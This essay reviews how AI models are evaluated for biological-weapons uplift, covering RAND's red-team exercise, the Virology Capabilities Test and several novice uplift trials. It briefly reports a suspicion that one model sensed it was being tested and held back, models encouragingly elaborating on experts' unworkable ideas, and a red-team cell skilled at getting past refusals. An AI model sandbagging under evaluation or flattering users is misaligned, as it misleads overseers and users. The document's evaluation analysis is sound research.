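Mouton and colleagues suggest that these low scores may mean a lack of biological and model knowledge limited the crimson cells, even with a model to help. That may be right, but the separate scores for biology and operations are odd. The members had been chosen for operational experience, yet one cell only equalled the internet-only red cell on operations, and the other got 1.25, the lowest operational score in the exercise. That second cell scored 3.00 for biology, well above the red cell with LLM A, even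 though that red cell was supposed to include a biologist. Knowing a cell's background would not have helped much to predict which half of its plan would be weak.

The crimson cells also cannot show how much a model helps people who know little biology, because RAND had no crimson cell working with the internet alone. Without the models, these teams might have done even worse, or they might have spent the time reading and done better.

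### Why the black cell did well

The black cell's viability score of 5.24 was the highest of the 15. To see whether its skill with models explained this, Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs for anything the cell had got out of LLM B that the other cells had not, and discussed the question with its members. They concluded that skill at getting past refusals had not influenced the result. The biology in the plan came mainly from diligent reading and good interpretation of published research, and the central operational ideas had not come from the model either.

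The black cell's score also isn't quite comparable with the others. The cell started and finished late, so only two biology experts and two operations experts assessed its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 points on average. A similar cut would leave the black cell with at most 4.74, whether applied to its viability score or to both of the scores behind it. It would then fall from first place, below the red cell with LLM A in the second scenario, which got 5.11 after full adjudication.

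The black cell's plan would still be well ahead in its own scenario, where the next-best plan scored 3.57. This is the fairer comparison, because the adjudicators considered the second scenario the easiest biologically. The discussion might have lowered an unusually high score by more than the average, but only a drop of more than a point and a half would have changed the order. The black cell probably wrote the best plan of the six, but there is no good evidence that its members' skill with models was the reason.

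They may have been good researchers. People who persist with a model that keeps refusing them may also persist with a difficult scientific paper. If so, experience with models would go together with good plans without causing them. The cell also shows that people's starting background can be a poor guide to what they know by the end of a seven-week exercise. Its members began without experience in biology and read enough to tie for the second-highest biology score of the 15 cells, while the crimson cells had the same opportunity and did much less with it.

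Mouton and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a team seems to account for more of the variation in scores than access to a model does. The clearest example is the three cells that used LLM B in the third scenario, which had the same model and task but scored from 1.94 (the corrected figure) to 5.24. Lowering the black cell's score from 5.24 to 4.74 still leaves a range of 2.8 points, while the average difference between having a model and not having one was 0.22. This comparison exaggerates somewhat, because it sets the extremes of a few cells against a difference between averages, but the gap is very wide.

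Differences in the cells' "make-up" included members' commitment and deadlines as well as their knowledge of the relevant research. Some cells thought the scenario's goal was out of reach and planned for a smaller one. With one black cell and two crimson cells, we can't separate the effect of a kind of knowledge from the effect of the three particular people on a team. RAND proposed using more cells in future, making their skills more alike, and giving everyone the same background information at the start. These changes would make the model's effect easier to see, but they would also remove most of the variation in expertise that someone choosing testers would want to study.

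The exercise also had no team of biologists chosen because they were new to language models, the group that would matter most for judging domain experts as testers. The red cells were meant to have both biology and model experience, the crimson cells had little of either, and the black cell had only model experience. Comparing a red cell with a crimson cell therefore changes at least two things. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity with models, RAND would have needed biologists of similar ability, some used to models and some not, working on the same task with the same model, as well as similar biologists working with the internet alone. Even then, the two-page introduction would have been a problem, because it gave every novice some knowledge of the models when the comparison required novices without it.

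### RAND's later reports on what models can do

RAND summarised the 2024 result by saying that existing models "did not measurably change" the risk of a biological attack, but its more recent publications are much less reassuring.

The sharpest change came in December 2025 with *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey questioned three 2024 models about a demanding virology procedure and judged that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, and that flawed safety assessments might be creating a false sense of security.

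Brent and McKelvey argue that much tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words, can be broken down into steps and choices that a model can describe. Many assessments treat tacit knowledge as a barrier because a model can only supply words. Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, recounts that he had no scientific training, relied heavily on online sources and solved one unexpected problem after another.

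The example counts against the idea that only trained people can manage difficult technical work. But he did the explosives work by 2011, without a language model. The example therefore shows how much a determined person can learn from the internet alone, which was the comparison in RAND's 2024 exercise, and provides little evidence of what a model would add. It also comes from chemistry, so applying it to handling viruses requires a separate argument. Brent and McKelvey make one, claiming that the explosives work was more complex than handling viruses.

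Their study does not really overturn the earlier one. They questioned the models and judged the answers themselves, which is closer to expert probing than to an experiment, and they had no group working without a model. RAND published the paper in a series for expert perspectives on policy, while the 2024 study was a research report. The two studies also tested different things. Someone could have an accurate account of a laboratory procedure and still have a bad plan for an attack, and a novice might still fail to carry out the procedure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 people, came much closer to testing whether novices could carry out such procedures, and found no significant difference in how many completed the whole workflow.

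Most of RAND's other recent work tests models without a human team. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried out software to do the adjudicators' job. They found that a model could give relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures, but said that the software's accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could draw firm conclusions about it. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) covers eight models that could act as agents, operating software and carrying out a series of steps. All eight produced biologically coherent DNA designs in at least some attempts. In August 2026 Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, reported that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative about the newest models, and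 that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

None of these reports repeats the comparison between teams with and without a model. They give good reason to think that models can do much more than they could in 2023. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that the leading models now match or outperform human experts in some areas relevant to biological threats. We can still only guess how much better a red cell would do with one of these models. Ella Guest, one of the three researchers behind the 2024 study, also co-wrote the 2026 report.

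Lee and colleagues addressed more directly than the 2024 exercise how much a biologist's knowledge helps when using a model. They gave seven models access to specialised research software, tested whether the models could choose the right program for a job, and then had them operate two programs. Many models scored around 80 per cent when asked which program performed a given function, but all did worse when they had to identify the right program from a realistic scenario. Refusals again interfered with the testing, as the leading closed models often declined the riskier questions or a filter stopped them from answering.

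For the tests with the two programs, RAND wrote the same request at several levels of biological detail to imitate users with increasing knowledge of the subject. The extra detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. This is probably because the agents often failed at handling data or working through the steps on their own, which extra biological detail didn't fix. Lee and colleagues conclude that even people with deep biological knowledge may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. However, RAND used prepared prompts instead of people, and a real biologist could have looked at the failed attempt and tried something else.

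## The virologists who wrote the Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's testers and RAND's teams worked with a model directly. Virologists can also contribute without using one, by writing questions and answers that other people use to test it. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about laboratory experiments, many of which have gone wrong. SecureBio published the first results in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* also lists researchers at MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC among those who carried out the study.

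Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent across the whole test. By mid-2026 the leading models scored higher than every virologist who had taken the test. How worrying that is depends a good deal on what the questions measure.

### From laboratory problems to questions

SecureBio wanted to test troubleshooting. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that researchers often have to interpret an ambiguous result, frequently a picture, and decide what to try next. They pick up much of the tacit knowledge this requires in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

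Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience in virology and averaged just under six. Many joined after an email, but SecureBio found the project hard to explain by email and had more success talking to dozens of virologists at a conference. In total, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott write in their AI Frontiers commentary, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), that many of the questions came from niche problems in the contributors' own experiments. They count 57 expert virologists, possibly because they left out people whose questions were cut.

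Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then dropped the questions that people without the relevant expertise could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 included an image. SecureBio also left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous, so the test covers standard techniques that scientists use every day for beneficial research.

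Suppose a student is growing baker's yeast on plates of agar jelly. She spreads the same yeast mixture on ten plates, all made from one recipe. Neat round colonies appear on the five plates she poured last week, but on the five she poured this morning the colonies have run together into smears. She has to pick out every true statement:

- The surface of the fresh plates was too wet.
- The yeast mixture was too concentrated.
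- Leaving the fresh plates to dry before use would probably have helped.
- The fresh agar contained more sugar.
- Keeping plates upside down stops water from dripping off the lid onto the colonies.

The first, third and fifth are true. A technician who has poured a few hundred plates would think of moisture at once. The second statement is the trap, because too much yeast can indeed make colonies merge, but the same mixture grew normally on the older plates. It takes someone who has seen beginners blame the wrong thing to write a wrong answer like that. (A web search would explain the smears within minutes, so this question would have failed SecureBio's check.)

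Each question in the VCT's multiple-choice version has four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the correct ones. This description comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used the test. Someone who guesses on *n* statements has one chance in 2ⁿ of getting the whole set right, which is one in 16 with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten. An ordinary exam question with four options gives a guesser one chance in four.

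### How the virologists and the models scored

Each virologist who took the test first listed their areas of expertise, and SecureBio chose questions to match. Nobody got a question they had helped write or review. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. About three dozen experts took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

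SecureBio published the first three results below in April 2025. The fourth comes from its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, and the last from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026.

| Model | Score on the VCT | Share of virologists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
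| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because SecureBio compared each model with each virologist on that virologist's own questions. The virologists' average of 22.1 per cent comes from questions that suited each of them, while the models' scores come from the whole test. With about three dozen virologists, 94 per cent means that o3 outscored all but about two.

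Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists. Those figures are higher than SecureBio's own from that spring, and the article does not describe how they were obtained.

The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the comparison. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the results, cites this delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before release. A company can release several models in the time it takes to recruit virologists and write and review the questions.

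### What the virologists could leave to others

The virologists supplied the problems and the plausible wrong answers, and judged what was correct. None of this required knowledge of machine learning. After they finished, SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched their performance on such problems would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, though every respondent said they did not currently use language models in their work.

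Their unfamiliarity with models did little harm because, unlike in the GPT-4 exercise, other people ran the models and handled the scoring.

The other half of the work, testing the models, does require knowing how they behave. Zhang and colleagues gave models the questions without worked examples, using evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. SecureBio runs each model at least ten times and averages the results, because a model's answer to the same question may vary between runs.

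Refusals are harder to score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a companion test on the viruses that worry biosecurity experts most. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give the model a low score even if it could have answered the questions correctly. Leaving them out would base the score on less than a tenth of the questions, which might not be typical.

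Tools can also distort a comparison. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result for GPT-6 Astra on another biology test from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. The model had access to web search during the test, unlike the models it was compared with. The choice of questions can also change the human baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the questions without images, for which it gives an expert average of 21.1 per cent, and puts the full Virology Capabilities Test at 279 questions instead of 322.

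Test questions or their answers can also end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found complete questions from two public benchmarks online. A model trained on those pages might have memorized the answers. A virologist can tell that an answer is right, but not whether the model worked it out or memorized it.

### Why the experts did so badly

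The expert average of 22 per cent is low partly because virologists had to judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit for it. Suppose that every question had six statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get all six right only 0.78⁶ of the time, or about 23 per cent. Someone who was right about 87 per cent of the statements would score about 43 per cent, so a fairly small advantage on single statements could nearly double a score. The statements in a real question are related, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why an average of 22 per cent does not mean that virologists know only a fifth of their subject.

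The models faced the same marking, however, so marking alone cannot explain why they did better. The ban on consulting colleagues may have mattered more. In SecureBio's account of the test, a virologist describes asking several colleagues for advice as a normal part of doctoral research. The test therefore compares models with virologists who could not use one of their usual ways of solving problems.

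SecureBio has another explanation for the result. The correct answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, which individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying. The models may be good at identifying it because they have absorbed the writings of the whole field. If so, the result shows that one person knows less than many people together, which is less surprising than the headline figures. The models' advice would still be just as useful to someone with a failed experiment.

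Relying on expert consensus creates a problem when the consensus is wrong. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. Either the models or the experts could be wrong in those cases, and asking more experts of the same kind may not settle which.

### Answering a question and doing an experiment

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, urges caution in interpreting the gap between 43.8 and 22.1 per cent, because accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. The 153-person laboratory trial found no significant gain, which is a good reason to take this concern seriously. SecureBio accepts that the VCT does not measure danger as such, and announced follow-up studies in real laboratories when it published the results.

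A related objection is that a person must already know a lot to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly agrees, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to become stuck. The VCT covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail to solve without experienced help.

This is a reasonable reply, but it overlooks how much the writer of a question contributes. In the yeast example, the writer knew that the age of the plates mattered, so the question mentions when the student poured each one. A real beginner might photograph the smears and describe the yeast but never mention the plates' age. The model would then have to ask about it, and a test with one question and one answer does not show whether it would. People also don't always make good use of a model's answers. Hindustan Times reports that novices who took the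 test with models' help averaged 28 per cent, well below the models alone.

Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the much stronger conclusion that publicly available models with virologists' skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have such skills now, while hundreds of millions could have them through a chatbot. This assumes that everyone with access to good advice could carry it out. The VCT supports the claim that the advice has become widely available, but it provides no evidence about how many people could use it.

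### What happens once models pass

Tests written by experts can lose their value quickly. When GPQA, a set of science questions by PhD-level experts, came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent and experts scored 70 per cent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent two years later. The VCT is still useful for comparing models with one another, because a model that scores 54 per cent has room to improve. It is less useful for comparing models with virologists, because there are few, if any, virologists left for the models to outscore.

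SecureBio has written further tests. Two follow the VCT's design, one on general molecular biology and the other on dangerous pathogens. A third, World Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. Its answers are written, and graders mark them against lists of points that an answer must or must not contain. This prevents guessing from a list of options but makes a human baseline harder to obtain. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the only expert the model failed to beat on World Class Bio had answered just two questions, too few to show much about that expert's ability.

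*ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a newer test for models that use software and carry out tasks in several steps. Its design principles include precisely specified human baselines, which are difficult to establish if the task takes hours and few people can do it.

### How developers have used the scores

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, xAI added safeguards because of the VCT study. The newsletter does not describe the safeguards. The Center helped create the test, so it has an interest in showing that the test had an effect. Hindustan Times also reports that such results influenced developers' decisions to add protections.

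OpenAI uses scores on biology tests as a warning that a model may have become dangerous, not as proof. It rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025 OpenAI applied its precautions for "High" capability to ChatGPT Agent, although the *ChatGPT agent* system card acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

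Infobae reported on GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026. OpenAI tested the model's knowledge of biological risk with a test it had developed with Gryphon Scientific, on which the indicative threshold for a High rating was 80 per cent. The model scored 78.3 per cent if refusals did not count as correct answers and 85.0 per cent if they did. OpenAI used the second figure because safety training may hide what a model knows. With this adjustment the model passed the thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating. A biologist could have checked every question on the test without noticing that the model passed the threshold only because refusals counted as correct.

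Hendrycks and Hiscott object that companies have begun to set thresholds so high that a real virologist might not reach them. They argue that a developer who considers a model safe because it scores below today's best models could be dismissing the abilities of people who are certainly skilled enough to cause harm. This is a good argument for keeping a human baseline even after models have passed it. The baseline no longer helps to rank the best models, but it still shows what level of human skill a given score represents.

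### Longer tasks and unpublished experiments

OpenAI has since recruited scientists to write tasks that resemble everyday scientific work more than exam questions. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The team first asked practising scientists what they did most often and sorted the replies into seven kinds of work, including troubleshooting, designing experiments and explaining results. LifeSciBench is meant to measure how useful models are to scientists, but the same skills could also help someone who intends harm.

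The scientists also wrote the marking schemes, which average 25 criteria per task. In one task, a model has to recommend treatments for a cancer patient from data on a tissue sample. It gets ten points for identifying the two tumour regions and three for warning that one type of therapy may not work well. Unlike the VCT, these schemes give credit for partly correct answers. The best of the five models, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6 per cent of the points on average but passed only 36.1 per cent of the tasks, because a pass required 70 per cent of the points.

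A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and more than 96 per cent agreed that they were realistic, well grounded and useful for assessing models. This is good evidence that scientists recognise their own work in the tasks. Unlike SecureBio's baseline for the VCT, the review did not measure how well scientists would do on them.

OpenAI is looking for more contributors. In *Help build the next generation of life-science evaluations*, it asks for a PhD or equivalent training in a life science, research experience, and enthusiasm for better evaluations, but not for knowledge of machine learning.

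Bio-Probe, a still newer test, uses scientists' results instead of their questions. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public, from experiments they had done in 2025 or 2026, according to OpenAI's description, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

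OpenAI's test avoids two of the VCT's difficulties. The correct answer comes from an experiment, so it does not depend on a few experts agreeing, and a model is unlikely to have seen an unpublished result in training. But with only 21 results, each one would change the score by almost five percentage points if OpenAI simply counted right and wrong predictions. A model that always predicted success would also do well if most of the hypotheses were correct. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

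GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects the model sensed it was being tested and held back. His evidence is circumstantial, and an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in a different kind of test.

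## Trials that measure how much a model helps people do biology

Uplift studies measure how much a beginner would gain from a model that does well on the virology test. The main trials after RAND's exercise had more participants, and one used a real laboratory. Two of them tested models from about the same period, mostly mid-2025. One found that the models did not measurably help people complete a sequence of laboratory tasks, and the other found that they more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks.

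### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

In January 2024, the month RAND published its results, OpenAI published its own trial with 100 people. According to *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), half had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other half were students who had taken at least one university biology course, though they turned out to be more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4.

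Gryphon Scientific, which had also helped RAND, wrote five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Each participant did all five in a supervised session of up to five hours, and most needed about three. No one did laboratory work. A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert and then a model checked the scores. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it, since in practice those steps would fail without it.

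OpenAI did more to help people use the model than RAND had with its two-page introduction. It trained participants to draw out GPT-4's abilities and to avoid common failures, gave them time to practise, and had facilitators answer their questions.

With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. The students' answers scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each group, the trial could have detected only very large ones. GPT-4 did not save time either. Some of the gain in completeness may come from length, because models write long answers, while people searching the internet may not write down every detail they find.

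OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests. The students may have asked equally good questions and got more refusals, so a larger gain among the experts would not show that they asked better questions.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports what 153 novices could do in a laboratory, whereas OpenAI had measured what people could write down. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The few earlier trials of this kind were short or involved ten people or fewer.

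Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, but nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They all had four hours of training in using language models, with no examples from the tasks ahead. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were turned off.

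The trial used five tasks to represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small amounts of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included things they did not need. They could make as many attempts as they liked but could not ask anyone for help.

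Biologists chose tasks that needed the relevant skills but used harmless materials, and kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the whole process. An advisory board that included specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security commented on the design and authorised publication after considering its risks. Active Site's staff ran the laboratory and assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. Each participant had a secret code and a nickname, and two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the samples.

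Judging success involved less opinion in this trial than in RAND's or OpenAI's, because instruments counted living cells and a sequencing company read the DNA. Biologists still had to decide what counted as success. For virus production, they lowered the pass mark to a fifth of the original after the trial ended, to match what their own staff could achieve. They did not yet know who was in which group, which makes the change less worrying.

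These are the shares of each group that succeeded:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(The researchers give the percentages for cells and for the core sequence directly. The others follow from the differences and ratios they report.)

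Five people with only the internet completed the core sequence, as did four people with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The closest to significance is for keeping cells alive (p = 0.059), where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded at that task, against 62.5 per cent of those with only the internet, and this difference was significant. It is probably the trial's best evidence that models helped anyone finish a task, but it is one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for the number they made.

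People with models also got further before they failed. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant, and a senior member of the team, writing for METR (2026), reports signs that models helped at individual steps.

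### What an estimate of 1.4 permits

Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence, too few to learn much about the models' effect. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8 per cent would finish with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with models. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

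The researchers therefore added an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks, so that each task informed the estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

If 20 out of 100 novices would manage a laboratory task with only the internet, the central estimate implies that about 28 would manage it with a model. The interval runs from about 15, which would mean the model hindered them, to about 52, so it includes the possibility of no effect. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is an 85.5 per cent chance that the models helped at least a little. A tenfold gain is very unlikely for these novices, tasks and models, but a doubling is compatible with the results.

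The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although four people with models completed it, compared with five without. These counts carry so little information that the estimate depends mostly on the other results. The analysis assumes that a model which helps people look after cells will probably also help them assemble DNA, and the results for DNA give some reason to doubt that.

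The low completion rates also surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The laboratory researchers report that respondents to this companion survey predicted completion rates of 12 per cent with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. Both forecasts were far too high. Biologists whom the laboratory team consulted had also made the work sound easier than it was for novices. But keeping cells alive, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor, was easier than expected.

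Expert probing relies on similar guesses about novices. In this case, the specialists' guesses could be checked against a result, and they were wrong about both the difficulty of the work and the size of the benefit. Their knowledge of biology seems to have been a poor guide to what beginners would find hard.

### How the novices used the models

Participants with models sent them 23 messages a day on average. Excluding Anthropic's models, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph would be an obvious way to ask whether cells looked healthy. Participants with and without models both said that YouTube had helped them most. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

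The conversations suggest that the benefit depended on the task. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for looking after cells, but for assembling DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, another senior member of the team, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

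A biologist might have recognised some of these errors. An experienced user of language models might have distrusted a long DNA sequence from a chatbot and checked it with dedicated software. A novice in biology with four hours of training in language models was poorly equipped to do either, so it is hard to tell how much the poor results were due to the models and how much to the people using them.

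People who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, the only task with enough successes for such a comparison. Previous experience with language models made no measurable difference on that task either. This is weak evidence against the idea that more practice would have helped, because the number of words someone exchanges with a chatbot measures effort more than skill, and a participant who is stuck may well type the most. The researchers suspect that using the models well required more expertise than the participants' training provided. To test this, they would have needed to train some novices for much longer and compare them with the rest.

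### Written and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from models in computer-based work. They recruited two groups of biology novices. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, worked on written questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, either with or without models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

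Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures. Even the low end of that interval is a substantial gain, unlike the low end of the laboratory trial's interval.

On the virology test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without. With models, they beat the virologists' average of about 22 per cent, but they could spend an hour and a half on each task, at least three times as long as the virologists. On the companion test about dangerous pathogens, novices scored 41.3 per cent with models and 10.4 per cent without. On a test of general molecular biology, experts outscored novices who had models, by 32.5 to 25.3 per cent.

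On one long virology task, people with models scored 53.4 per cent and people without them scored 58.2 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Both groups had received the research paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read the literature rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. However, this is only one task, and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

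All the scores on written questions come from the same ten people. Some participants in the two groups had experience evaluating models or writing prompts for them. These participants were novices in biology but not in using models, almost the reverse of the virologists and chemists whom developers recruit as testers.

The study's most alarming claim about safeguards is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting risky information. That figure is the share of model users whose written notes gave no sign of difficulty, so someone who met a refusal and did not mention it would have counted as having no trouble. The same automated labelling found refusals by a model in the notes of 25 per cent of participants with models and 22 per cent of those without. Some of those without models may have been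 recalling earlier tasks, but the result still gives reason to doubt the labels.

### Why novices scored below the models

The novices scored 28 per cent on the virology test, 10 to 16 points below what two of the models available to them scored alone. In SecureBio's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received a third of the novices' messages, scored 37.6 per cent, and o3 scored 43.8 per cent. Hindustan Times made the novices look like worse users by comparing their score with the 55 to 61 per cent that the latest models in May 2026 achieved alone, a gap of about 30 points. The novices had used models from 2025.

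Even this comparison is approximate, because the novices worked on 60 tasks from the test while SecureBio's scores cover all 322 questions, and some of the novices' messages went to other models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor strategies for using models. But poor questioning can hardly be the main reason, because participants had each question in full, in an expert's words, and could have pasted it into a chat window and copied out the answer. Anyone who always did this with o3 should have scored about 44 per cent. More likely, participants rejected correct answers, or chose badly when two models disagreed. In their notes, 83 per cent described trying to check what a model had told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers.

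Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Deferring makes sense on a test that the model can answer better than the user, but when choosing DNA in Active Site's laboratory, it meant ordering the wrong materials. Novices need some idea of when to trust the model, and people with models were poor judges of this. When they said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. People without models did worse, at about 35 per cent.

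One result suggests that people can add something to what a model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But this result deserves little weight. This part of the study had only 18 tasks with one participant each, and the researchers ended it early because a few people had found questions posted online.

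### Anthropic's trials

Developers also run trials on their own models. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 compared novices who worked with and without a model over an extended period. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices with a model did notably better on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

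More recently, Anthropic tested people with PhD-level training. Hindustan Times reports that those who had the company's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster than those with only the internet, and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments. All the protocols still contained critical errors that would have made the experiments fail. The newspaper does not report how many experts took part or how large the differences were, so readers cannot judge how firm the result is.

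As in the novice trial that Anthropic described in March 2025, better scores did not mean a working plan. Whether any plan is free of fatal errors may matter more than how much the average score rises.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. That is a general reason to doubt large gains, and it fits the laboratory trial's results well. It would also suggest that experts gain the most, which Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks is likely. But even experts evidently miss some errors, since the PhD-level participants left critical ones in their protocols. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly.

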